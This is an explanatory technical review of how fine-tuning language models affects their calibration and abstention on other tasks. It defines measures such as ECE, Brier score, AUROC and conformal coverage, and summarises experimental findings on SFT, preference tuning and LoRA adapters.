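# Why fine-tuning a language model for one purpose can damage its calibration and abstention on other tasks

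## What are calibration and abstention, and how would damage to them show?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts such a model to a purpose: answering medical questions, replying in a style that people like, solving mathematics problems. Two useful properties can suffer along the way, even when the fine-tuning does what its developers wanted. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence, 80% are right. The other is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question has none or because the model does not know it. (Refusing a harmful request is something else, since there the model may well know the answer.)

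Fine-tuning can cause spillovers, which are puzzling changes in behaviour on tasks that the fine-tuning never included. Multi-task learning, the study of training one model on several tasks, offers three candidate explanations: negative transfer, where training on one task worsens performance on another; gradient conflict, where a small change to the model that helps one objective harms another; and Pareto trade-offs, where no available model improves one objective without worsening another. Testing these explanations requires measurements that distinguish a damaged model from an intact one, and developers seldom publish them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

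### What fine-tuning changes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is about 0.85 here.

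Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this model as a probability distribution over text that approximates the distribution of its training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, although they are trained only to predict the next token. Fine-tuning could therefore damage calibration that the model already has.

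Developers then apply one or more kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a set of given answers. Preference tuning moves the model towards responses that people rank higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those rankings and supplies a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, preference tuning mostly shapes style, and RLVR improves performance where a program can verify the result.

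Many experiments train only a small add-on, called an adapter, using low-rank adaptation, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is far smaller than either side of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. But while the adapter is switched on, the model adds BA for every prompt, whatever its subject, so it also uses an adapter trained on film reviews when somebody asks about contract law.

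### Four ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the token probability. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" right after the question. However, these probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five models on four question-answering datasets fixed and recomputed their probabilities with different preceding text. The average probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt the model had originally answered.

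A researcher can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If seven of the ten answers name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, but it works even when the model words the same answer differently.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This requires no access to the model's internals, and the stated percentage is what users read. But it can depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared in the model's own turn than when it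 appeared in the user's.

Whether a model abstains also indicates its confidence, but less clearly, because abstention also depends on the model's threshold, which is how much confidence it requires before answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, recorded its token-based confidence, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with a threshold of about 77%. Fine-tuning could therefore suppress abstention either by inflating confidence or by lowering the threshold. For example, a model that is 70% confident abstains if its threshold is 77%, but would answer if fine-tuning lowered the threshold to 60%, even with no change in calibration.

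Kumaran and colleagues found both routes when they pushed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, towards high or low confidence. The abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. In their statistical breakdown, shifted confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and a changed decision rule for 26%. They also found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention beyond what token-based confidence could predict, although it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

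Even without retraining, a change can improve calibration by one reading of a model's confidence and worsen it by another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without its chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns), keeping the weights the same. When they read the probabilities of the answer letters, the template raised the calibration error, which the next paragraphs define, from 0.12 to 0.17. When they asked the model whether a given answer was correct and read the probability of "true", the template lowered the error from 0.28 to 0.23.

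### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten groups each a tenth wide, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

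The Brier score, which does not use groups, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

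Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gets six right. After someone fine-tunes it on another task, it gives the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.98.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.384 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All ten answers fall into one confidence group both before and after fine-tuning, so ECE is the difference between confidence and accuracy, which rises from 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 to 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. Before fine-tuning, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. After fine-tuning, the contributions are 0.0004 and 0.9604, and the average is 0.384. Accuracy is 0.60 both times, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the damage.

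AUROC is also unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the confidences, and these were tied before and after. It is useful alongside the other two measures because it shows whether that order has worsened. If fine-tuning raises every confidence but keeps the order, rescaling the confidences afterwards can repair the model, but rescaling cannot restore an order that has been lost. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models and found that good calibration did not guarantee good ranking of right over wrong answers, and that high accuracy guaranteed neither.

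A low ECE does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave all ten answers in the example a confidence of 0.60 would have an ECE of zero, even though those scores would not indicate which six were right. Its Brier score would be 0.24, and a model that could tell the right answers from the wrong ones would have a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

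ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises, which matters for fine-tuning because raising accuracy is often the aim. Suppose training lifts accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85 for the model that attaches 0.90 to everything. ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.05, but the model still attaches 0.90 to each remaining error, so a user who meets one gets no more warning than before. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out the problem and adds a variant, positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE isolates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it does not fully solve this problem, since it also falls from 0.30 to 0.05 in the example. Reporting average confidence on the wrong answers separately would show that it had stayed at 0.90.

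Calibration measures are hard to interpret when accuracy is very high or very low. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence yields a deceptively low ECE on an easy test. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.02. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's accuracy on four-option questions in Chinese was 23.1%, which is below chance. Its ECE was the worst of any language tested, but its Brier score was nearly the best outside English. The paper advises against interpreting calibration measures at all when accuracy is at or below chance.

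### Conformal coverage

Some systems return a set of candidate answers instead of one. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled questions that were not used in training, looks at the probability the model gives to the true answer of each, and picks a threshold that about 90% of those probabilities exceed. For each new question, the set includes every answer whose probability is above the threshold. The guarantee holds as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones and the model stays the same. Coverage is the rate at which the sets actually contain the true answer.

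Fine-tuning breaks the second condition. Suppose the threshold includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.10, and on one question the model gives 0.80 to a wrong option, 0.12 to the correct one, and the rest to two others. The set contains the wrong option and the correct one. If fine-tuning changes their probabilities to 0.90 and 0.06, the set no longer contains the correct option. An accuracy test would record one error both before and after, because the top answer is the same.

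Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) observed drops of this kind in *Continual Calibration*. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to judge the sentiment of short film-review excerpts. They then tested the model again on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, using the threshold they had set before the training. Coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by two points.

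That number deserves some suspicion. The model's accuracy on MNLI was 0.30 to begin with, and guessing among the three labels would have done about as well. The figures also come from a single training run. They show that an old threshold can fail badly, but they are weak evidence that a model could do the task and its confidence became less useful for detecting errors. When Shihab and colleagues refitted the threshold for each task on 200 labelled examples held out from training, coverage typically returned to within two points of the target. However, a lower threshold can restore coverage by admitting more answers. A set containing all three labels has perfect coverage but gives the user no information, so set size should be reported alongside coverage.

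### Measuring abstention

The main reference for abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets. A response counts as an abstention if it refrains from directly answering, which includes expressing uncertainty or pointing out what the question leaves out. The benchmark covers six kinds of question: those where nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the intent is unclear. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.

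Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were called for. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has 100% recall, so recall has to be read together with the rate of needless abstention, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, call this the over-abstention rate, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists it as an over-conservativeness score.

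Precision is an imperfect substitute because it depends on the mix of questions. A model that abstains on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones has a precision of 80/85, or 94%. With 900 answerable questions instead of 100, and the same abstention rates, it would abstain needlessly on 45 and its precision would fall to 64%. Kirichenko and colleagues report precision but focus on recall because they found precision generally high. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) presents results more plainly, with accuracy on answerable questions next to abstention on unanswerable ones.

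Kirichenko and colleagues use another language model to decide whether a long, hedged reply amounts to an abstention. That model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the models being tested could come from the judge. The term "needless" can also mislead, because a model may not know the answer to a question that has one. Every question in the GPT-4o experiment by Kumaran and colleagues had a correct option, so all of GPT-4o's abstentions, on 56.6% of the questions, count as needless by the definition above. But GPT-4o had answered 36% of the questions wrongly when it could not abstain, and abstaining on those would have been sensible.

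Accuracy is a misleading measure of damage to abstention because it can rise when a model stops abstaining. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. If fine-tuning makes it guess on those 40, it will get about 10 right by chance. Its accuracy will rise from 60% to about 70%, but it will also give about 30 wrong answers, when before it gave none.

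### Where damage can appear

Damage can appear on the trained task itself, in new questions of the kind used in the fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This is solid evidence that the training harmed calibration in mathematics, but it doesn't show what happened to the model's answers about law.

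Damage can also appear on other questions in the same domain. For their benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the information needed to solve school mathematics problems. A model trained to solve such problems has practised the subject, but recognising that a problem has no solution is a different task. The benchmark also includes moral dilemmas, geography and medical questions, which are closer to the third place where damage can appear, unrelated tasks. The reasoning-tuned models abstained less than their predecessors, both on the mathematics and science questions and over the whole benchmark. However, the overall average combines questions from the training domain with less related ones, so it cannot by itself show how far the damage spread.

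It is not always clear which tasks fall outside the training. For an adapter trained on film reviews, an unrelated task is easy to name. But preference tuning often uses prompts about nearly everything, which makes it hard to find a test that the training did not cover, or to say what would count as spillover.

To show spillover, a study has to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, on the same test, with no examples of that kind in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues come close by comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model DeepSeek made it from. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain differences in their results. The prompt, chat template and method of measuring confidence also have to stay the same.

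Conflicting results on Qwen3, a family of open models, show how much those last conditions matter. Tao and colleagues found that the versions with instruction and preference training had lower ECE than the base versions on all three confidence readings they tried. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 with the same prompt for both versions. Tao and colleagues had the models reason briefly before answering a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, and scored confidence in the answer given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities of all four answer letters immediately after each MMLU question. Because the test, the prompt and the confidence reading all differed between the studies, the contradiction cannot be attributed to any one of them.

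## Does supervised fine-tuning on one task make a model overconfident on others?

Usually it does, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, on which nearly all the measurements were made. After SFT, these models mostly become more confident on tests outside the training data without a matching gain in accuracy. Calibration error rises by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than 25, though in a minority of cases confidence stays the same or falls. However, most of the clean measurements were taken after broad instruction tuning. There is less evidence about training on a single narrow task, and some of it has serious problems.

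### Training on film reviews, testing on other tasks

Shihab and colleagues, whose MNLI result appeared above, ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned five models (Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Llama-3 1B and 8B, and Mistral 7B) on eight sequences of tasks, using a rank-16 LoRA adapter and 10,000 training examples per task. One sequence contained six short language tests from the GLUE benchmark. Others moved from general question answering to law or medicine, from one news topic to another, or from easier to harder exam questions. The researchers set each task's conformal threshold for 90% coverage and kept it fixed while the model changed.

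The most useful evidence comes from the first step of the GLUE sequence, which trained Pythia-1.4B only to judge the sentiment of film-review excerpts. After that step, coverage had fallen on all five of the other tasks, which the model had not yet been fine-tuned on.

| Untouched task | Accuracy before | Coverage before | Coverage after film-review training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? (three labels) | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
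| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| QNLI: does the text answer the question? | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? (two labels) | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The average fall was 28 points, and the largest was 53, on MNLI. The probabilities of a task's labels add up to one, so any probability the true label lost went to wrong labels.

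Later steps were less uniform. Measuring coverage after each task on those of the six that the model had not yet trained on gives 15 measurements over the whole sequence. Coverage was below its starting value in 12 of them, above it in two and unchanged in one. It also fluctuated. On QNLI it fell from 0.87 to 0.64 after training on film reviews, rose to 0.96 after paraphrases and fell to 0.45 after grammar. The 0.96 is not much of a recovery, because QNLI has two labels and the model had started below chance on it, so many of the sets probably contained both labels.

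Shihab and colleagues also report losses at the end of each sequence for 35 pairings of a model with a classification sequence. In every pairing, coverage fell by 13 to 33 points and accuracy by 3 to 12 points. They report an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, although their rounded figures give an average closer to 4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B on GLUE, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy fell by only three points.

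These end-of-sequence figures are weaker evidence of spillover than they look, because by then the model has been trained on every task in the sequence. The losses therefore measure how well it retains what it learned, not what happens to tasks it was not trained on. One of the figures also conflicts with the step-by-step results. For Pythia-1.4B on GLUE, step-by-step coverage averages 0.93 after the last task, slightly above the initial 0.90, but the end-of-sequence figure is a 15-point loss. The step-by-step results come from one training run and the loss is averaged over three, but runs typically varied by one to three points, far too little to explain the difference.

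The results don't clearly support Shihab and colleagues' suggestion that larger models suffer more. Llama-3 8B lost more coverage on average than Llama-3 1B (24.6 points against 17.6), but the larger Pythia model lost less than the smaller one (17.9 against 20.7).

### Why coverage can fall while accuracy holds

As in the four-option example above, a shift in probabilities can push the true label below the threshold without changing which label has the highest probability.

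Shihab and colleagues tested this account on Pythia-1.4B's GLUE sequence. They scored each question by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. They then compared the distributions of scores before and after each training step using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. For example, if 60% of scores were below 1 before training and 35% afterwards, the distance is at least 0.25. Across all tasks and steps, the distance explained 89% of the variance in the change in coverage, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

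The 18% is more informative because it means that a developer who watches only accuracy will miss most changes in coverage. It also fits the paper's finding that methods designed to preserve accuracy left most of the coverage loss in place. The 89% is high largely because of how the two measures are defined. Coverage is the share of scores on the permitted side of the threshold, so a change in coverage is the gap between the two curves at the threshold, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between them. The 89% therefore confirms that the probabilities shifted, but it doesn't explain why an adapter trained on film reviews would shift them on a test of logical inference.

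### How much of the fall is an out-of-date threshold?

Shihab and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to stale thresholds rather than an irreparable loss of ability, because refitting the thresholds largely restored coverage. But stale thresholds were probably not the only problem, because ECE, which measures calibration without a threshold, also spiked over the same GLUE sequence, most of all on tasks with more labels, such as MNLI.

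A bigger worry is that Pythia-1.4B was close to guessing on RTE and QNLI as well as on MNLI, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The Llama-3 8B result is probably more relevant to models people use, but it is one of the end-of-sequence figures, which have the problems described above.

The tasks are also nearly all classification or multiple choice. For the one sequence that ended in writing code, Shihab and colleagues had to replace coverage with a rougher measure, whether any admitted program passed its tests. That measure fell by 20 to 25 points, but they treat the result as exploratory because the conformal guarantee does not apply to this measure.

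### Calibration error before and after instruction tuning

Tests that compare ECE before and after SFT avoid the threshold problem. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on Tulu 3, a large collection of instructions with model answers. Calibration on the English MMLU exam got worse in all three families. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the comparison with a second instruction collection, OpenHermes, and with exams in many languages. These are the ECE values on GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option questions in 42 languages:

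| Model | Before SFT | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six cases. Accuracy also rose, by one to five points, so confidence must have risen by more than accuracy did. Mistral's ECE rose by only one to three points, while Gemma's rose by 27 after fine-tuning on one dataset and 13 after the other. Gemma is the smallest of the three models, but the comparison includes only one model per family, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of family.

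MMLU-ProX is a harder exam, with up to ten options per question and 29 languages. ECE on this exam rose for Gemma and Llama but fell for Mistral, from 0.150 to about 0.13. In total, ECE rose in ten of twelve comparisons. The MMLU-ProX results deserve less weight because none of the models got more than about 31% of the questions right.

An exam may not count as a different task for a model trained on a broad set of instructions, because those instructions may include similar questions. Huang and colleagues' best case is Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data. The model's accuracy on the Yoruba questions did not change, but its confidence rose. The subjects and the multiple-choice format may still have been familiar, but the model had learned nothing that would justify more confidence in its Yoruba answers.

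*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) makes a similar comparison between Pythia-7B and Dolly-v2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. On four-option questions about cause and effect, ECE was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. Instruction tuning made the model more confident, lowering the entropy of its answer probabilities from 1.32 to 0.92, where 1.39 means a perfectly even spread over the four options. But Pythia had a low ECE because it was unsure of the answers and spread its probabilities almost evenly, which gives a low ECE even to a model that is guessing.

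### Narrow training and unrelated questions

Few experiments train a model on a narrow task, test it on a clearly different one, and measure calibration before and after training. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors. The Brier score of its stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, worsened by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points, which would account for most of the change if the model had kept stating the same high confidence.

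In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.2 points on new OpenBookQA questions and between 17.6 and 23.4 on business, culture, history and psychology questions from MMLU. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is between 96% and 98% on all five tests. Confidence would then be about the same on every test, with ECE larger where accuracy was lower. The comparison has no figures from before the training, so it cannot show how much of that confidence the fine-tuning caused.

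In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the number of OpenBookQA training examples fixed and varied how many of them the model could already answer. Calibration worsened as that share grew, including on two tests outside the training data, a harder science exam and a set of mathematics problems. Since only the mix of examples differed, the choice of training data must have affected the model's confidence on tasks it was not trained on.

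### Cases where confidence stayed the same or fell

Even on the trained task, SFT does not consistently make confidence scores better or worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 216 combinations of six models (up to 14 billion parameters), three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 ways to compute confidence. It measures how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, which is discrimination more than calibration in the strict sense. After SFT, the ranking got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. Among the statistically significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better.

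Studies may disagree partly because they measure confidence differently. In the same experiments, confidence scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident after SFT, whereas scores based on agreement between repeated outputs tended to become underconfident. Most of the evidence for spillover above relies on token probabilities, so measuring agreement instead might have shown less overconfidence, or even underconfidence.

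A stranger case is a kind of training that aims directly at decisiveness and mostly fails to carry it to other subjects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, wanted models to give the same output every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token comes out on top when two tokens are nearly tied, so they added a penalty for near-ties to the usual training loss:

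penalty = max(0, m − (highest score − second-highest score))

The penalty is zero when the top token's score leads the second token's by at least the margin m. Otherwise it pushes the two scores apart, whether or not the top token is correct. After training on encyclopaedia text, the share of near-tied steps fell to 0.87 of its reference level on similar text, but only to 0.95 on mathematics problems and 0.97 on code. The typical gap between the top two tokens did not change on mathematics or code. A model trained on mathematics problems showed no clear gain on code.

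Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a penalty directly rewarding confidence barely affected other subjects, while Shihab and colleagues found that training on film reviews disrupted results on an inference test. These findings don't quite conflict. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models of about half a billion parameters or fewer for 200 steps, whereas Shihab and colleagues used over 900 steps per task. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also generally compared the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so their experiment shows that the extra decisiveness from the penalty barely spreads to other subjects. It has little bearing on how ordinary fine-tuning affects other tasks. They also measured the gap between two tokens, which is not a measure of calibration.

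The clearest reversal comes from Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained LoRA adapters for seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested the models on the same kind of questions in six other languages. They measured confidence by the entropy over the four answer options, which is zero bits when one option has all the probability and two bits when all four are equally likely. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, entropy rose by 0.42 bits on average, meaning the model became less confident. Its accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from noise with 100 questions per language.

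In Amharic, where the change was largest, the model was already overconfident before the training, although Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe the training as interfering with a calibrated model. Entropy in Amharic rose by 1.05 bits and cannot exceed two, so it started at 0.95 or lower. The top option's probability is at least 2 to the power of minus the entropy, so the model initially gave its preferred answer an average probability of at least 52%. Its accuracy was 37%, which means it was overconfident by at least 15 points. Training on the Arabic questions probably improved its calibration in Amharic.

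Among the other six models, entropy rose slightly in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1. It fell in two GPT-OSS models, but their accuracy rose by 22 and 33.5 points on average, so much of the added confidence was justified. The base version of Qwen3-8B was the only model of the six whose entropy fell with hardly any gain in accuracy, and its probability of the correct answer still rose by 0.05. These results do not measure calibration, because the experiment did not include ECE. The experiment also tested the trained task in new languages rather than a different task, which is a less demanding test than going from film reviews to logical inference.

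DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than any other model in these experiments whose size is public. Its entropy rose by 0.13 bits and the probability it gave to correct answers stayed the same, so there is no sign that overconfidence spread to other tasks. One model and one kind of training are not enough to conclude that large models avoid this problem.

The other result on a commercial-scale system shows that SFT can improve a model's confidence estimates on other tasks, at least when the training examples are about confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence, using the consistency of its own sampled answers as the target. Accuracy hardly changed. The stated confidence generally became better calibrated and better at separating right answers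 from wrong ones on common misconceptions, medicine and law, none of which were in the training.

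## What does preference tuning do to a model's confidence?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated but lost much of that calibration in post-training, which included RLHF. Since then, most of the evidence has come from outside researchers, who compare open models before and after such training.

Most of these studies find that confidence rises more than accuracy. It is harder to establish how much of this effect comes from preference tuning itself and whether the damage extends to tasks the preference data did not cover.

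### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and counted all four options in the ECE, not only the model's top choice.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
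| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE. In each family, the larger model's ECE rose less than half as much as the smaller one's, which suggests that size helps, although this comparison includes only three pairs.

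Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same result when they asked the models directly about each answer. They measured confidence as the probability of "true", a percentage the model stated, or a phrase it chose, such as "somewhat high". ECE rose after tuning for all six models with all three methods. The largest rise was in Gemma 3 4B, where ECE for the probability of "true" went from 0.02 to 0.58. Tao and colleagues, however, found the opposite on Qwen3.

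Tuned models can also be worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, drew 12 answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 0.778 and 0.681. When they divided the 12 samples among six paraphrases of each question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, while the base model's barely changed. Paraphrasing recovered about half of the gap between the models, so part of the loss came from the chat model's greater sensitivity to wording.

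These comparisons measure post-training as a single step. Developers usually run SFT before preference tuning, and SFT alone can raise ECE. Researchers need versions of the model saved between the stages to tell which stage caused the damage.

### Which stage does the damage?

There is a theoretical reason to expect the stages to differ. Pretraining and SFT both minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual text. This loss penalises miscalibration. Suppose each question in a group has two possible answers, and a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 when that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673.

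*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated about the meaning of its answers exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its loss. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of every wording of the model's top answer, by an amount that depends on how confident the model was. The paper then assumes that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, but it only partially proves this assumption.

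An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long mathematics problem, where the model must work through the steps first. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason step by step or for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which do not minimise this loss.

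The paper tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size, while many tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. A change of prompt can therefore worsen calibration without any tuning.

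The most informative comparison tests Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found the same result with a different measure of confidence, the probabilities of the answer letters. They also started from a Mistral 7B model after SFT, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset. Calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA became significantly worse than before DPO. So in this model family, preference tuning damaged calibration beyond any damage SFT had done.

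The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, so it is consistent with the evidence that SFT raises ECE. A model can minimise its loss on a small set of instructions while becoming miscalibrated on an exam.

Preference tuning does not always make calibration worse. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned an older model, LLaMA 7B, on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions and answers, and its calibration got worse. They then ran RLHF for three epochs (passes through the data) and found no significant further harm. One possible reason is that they used LoRA for the RLHF stage. LoRA did much less damage to calibration than training all the weights in their SFT runs, so it may also have limited the harm from RLHF. Overconfidence also does not necessarily mean fewer abstentions, since SFT and DPO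 often raised abstention recall in the Tülu models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

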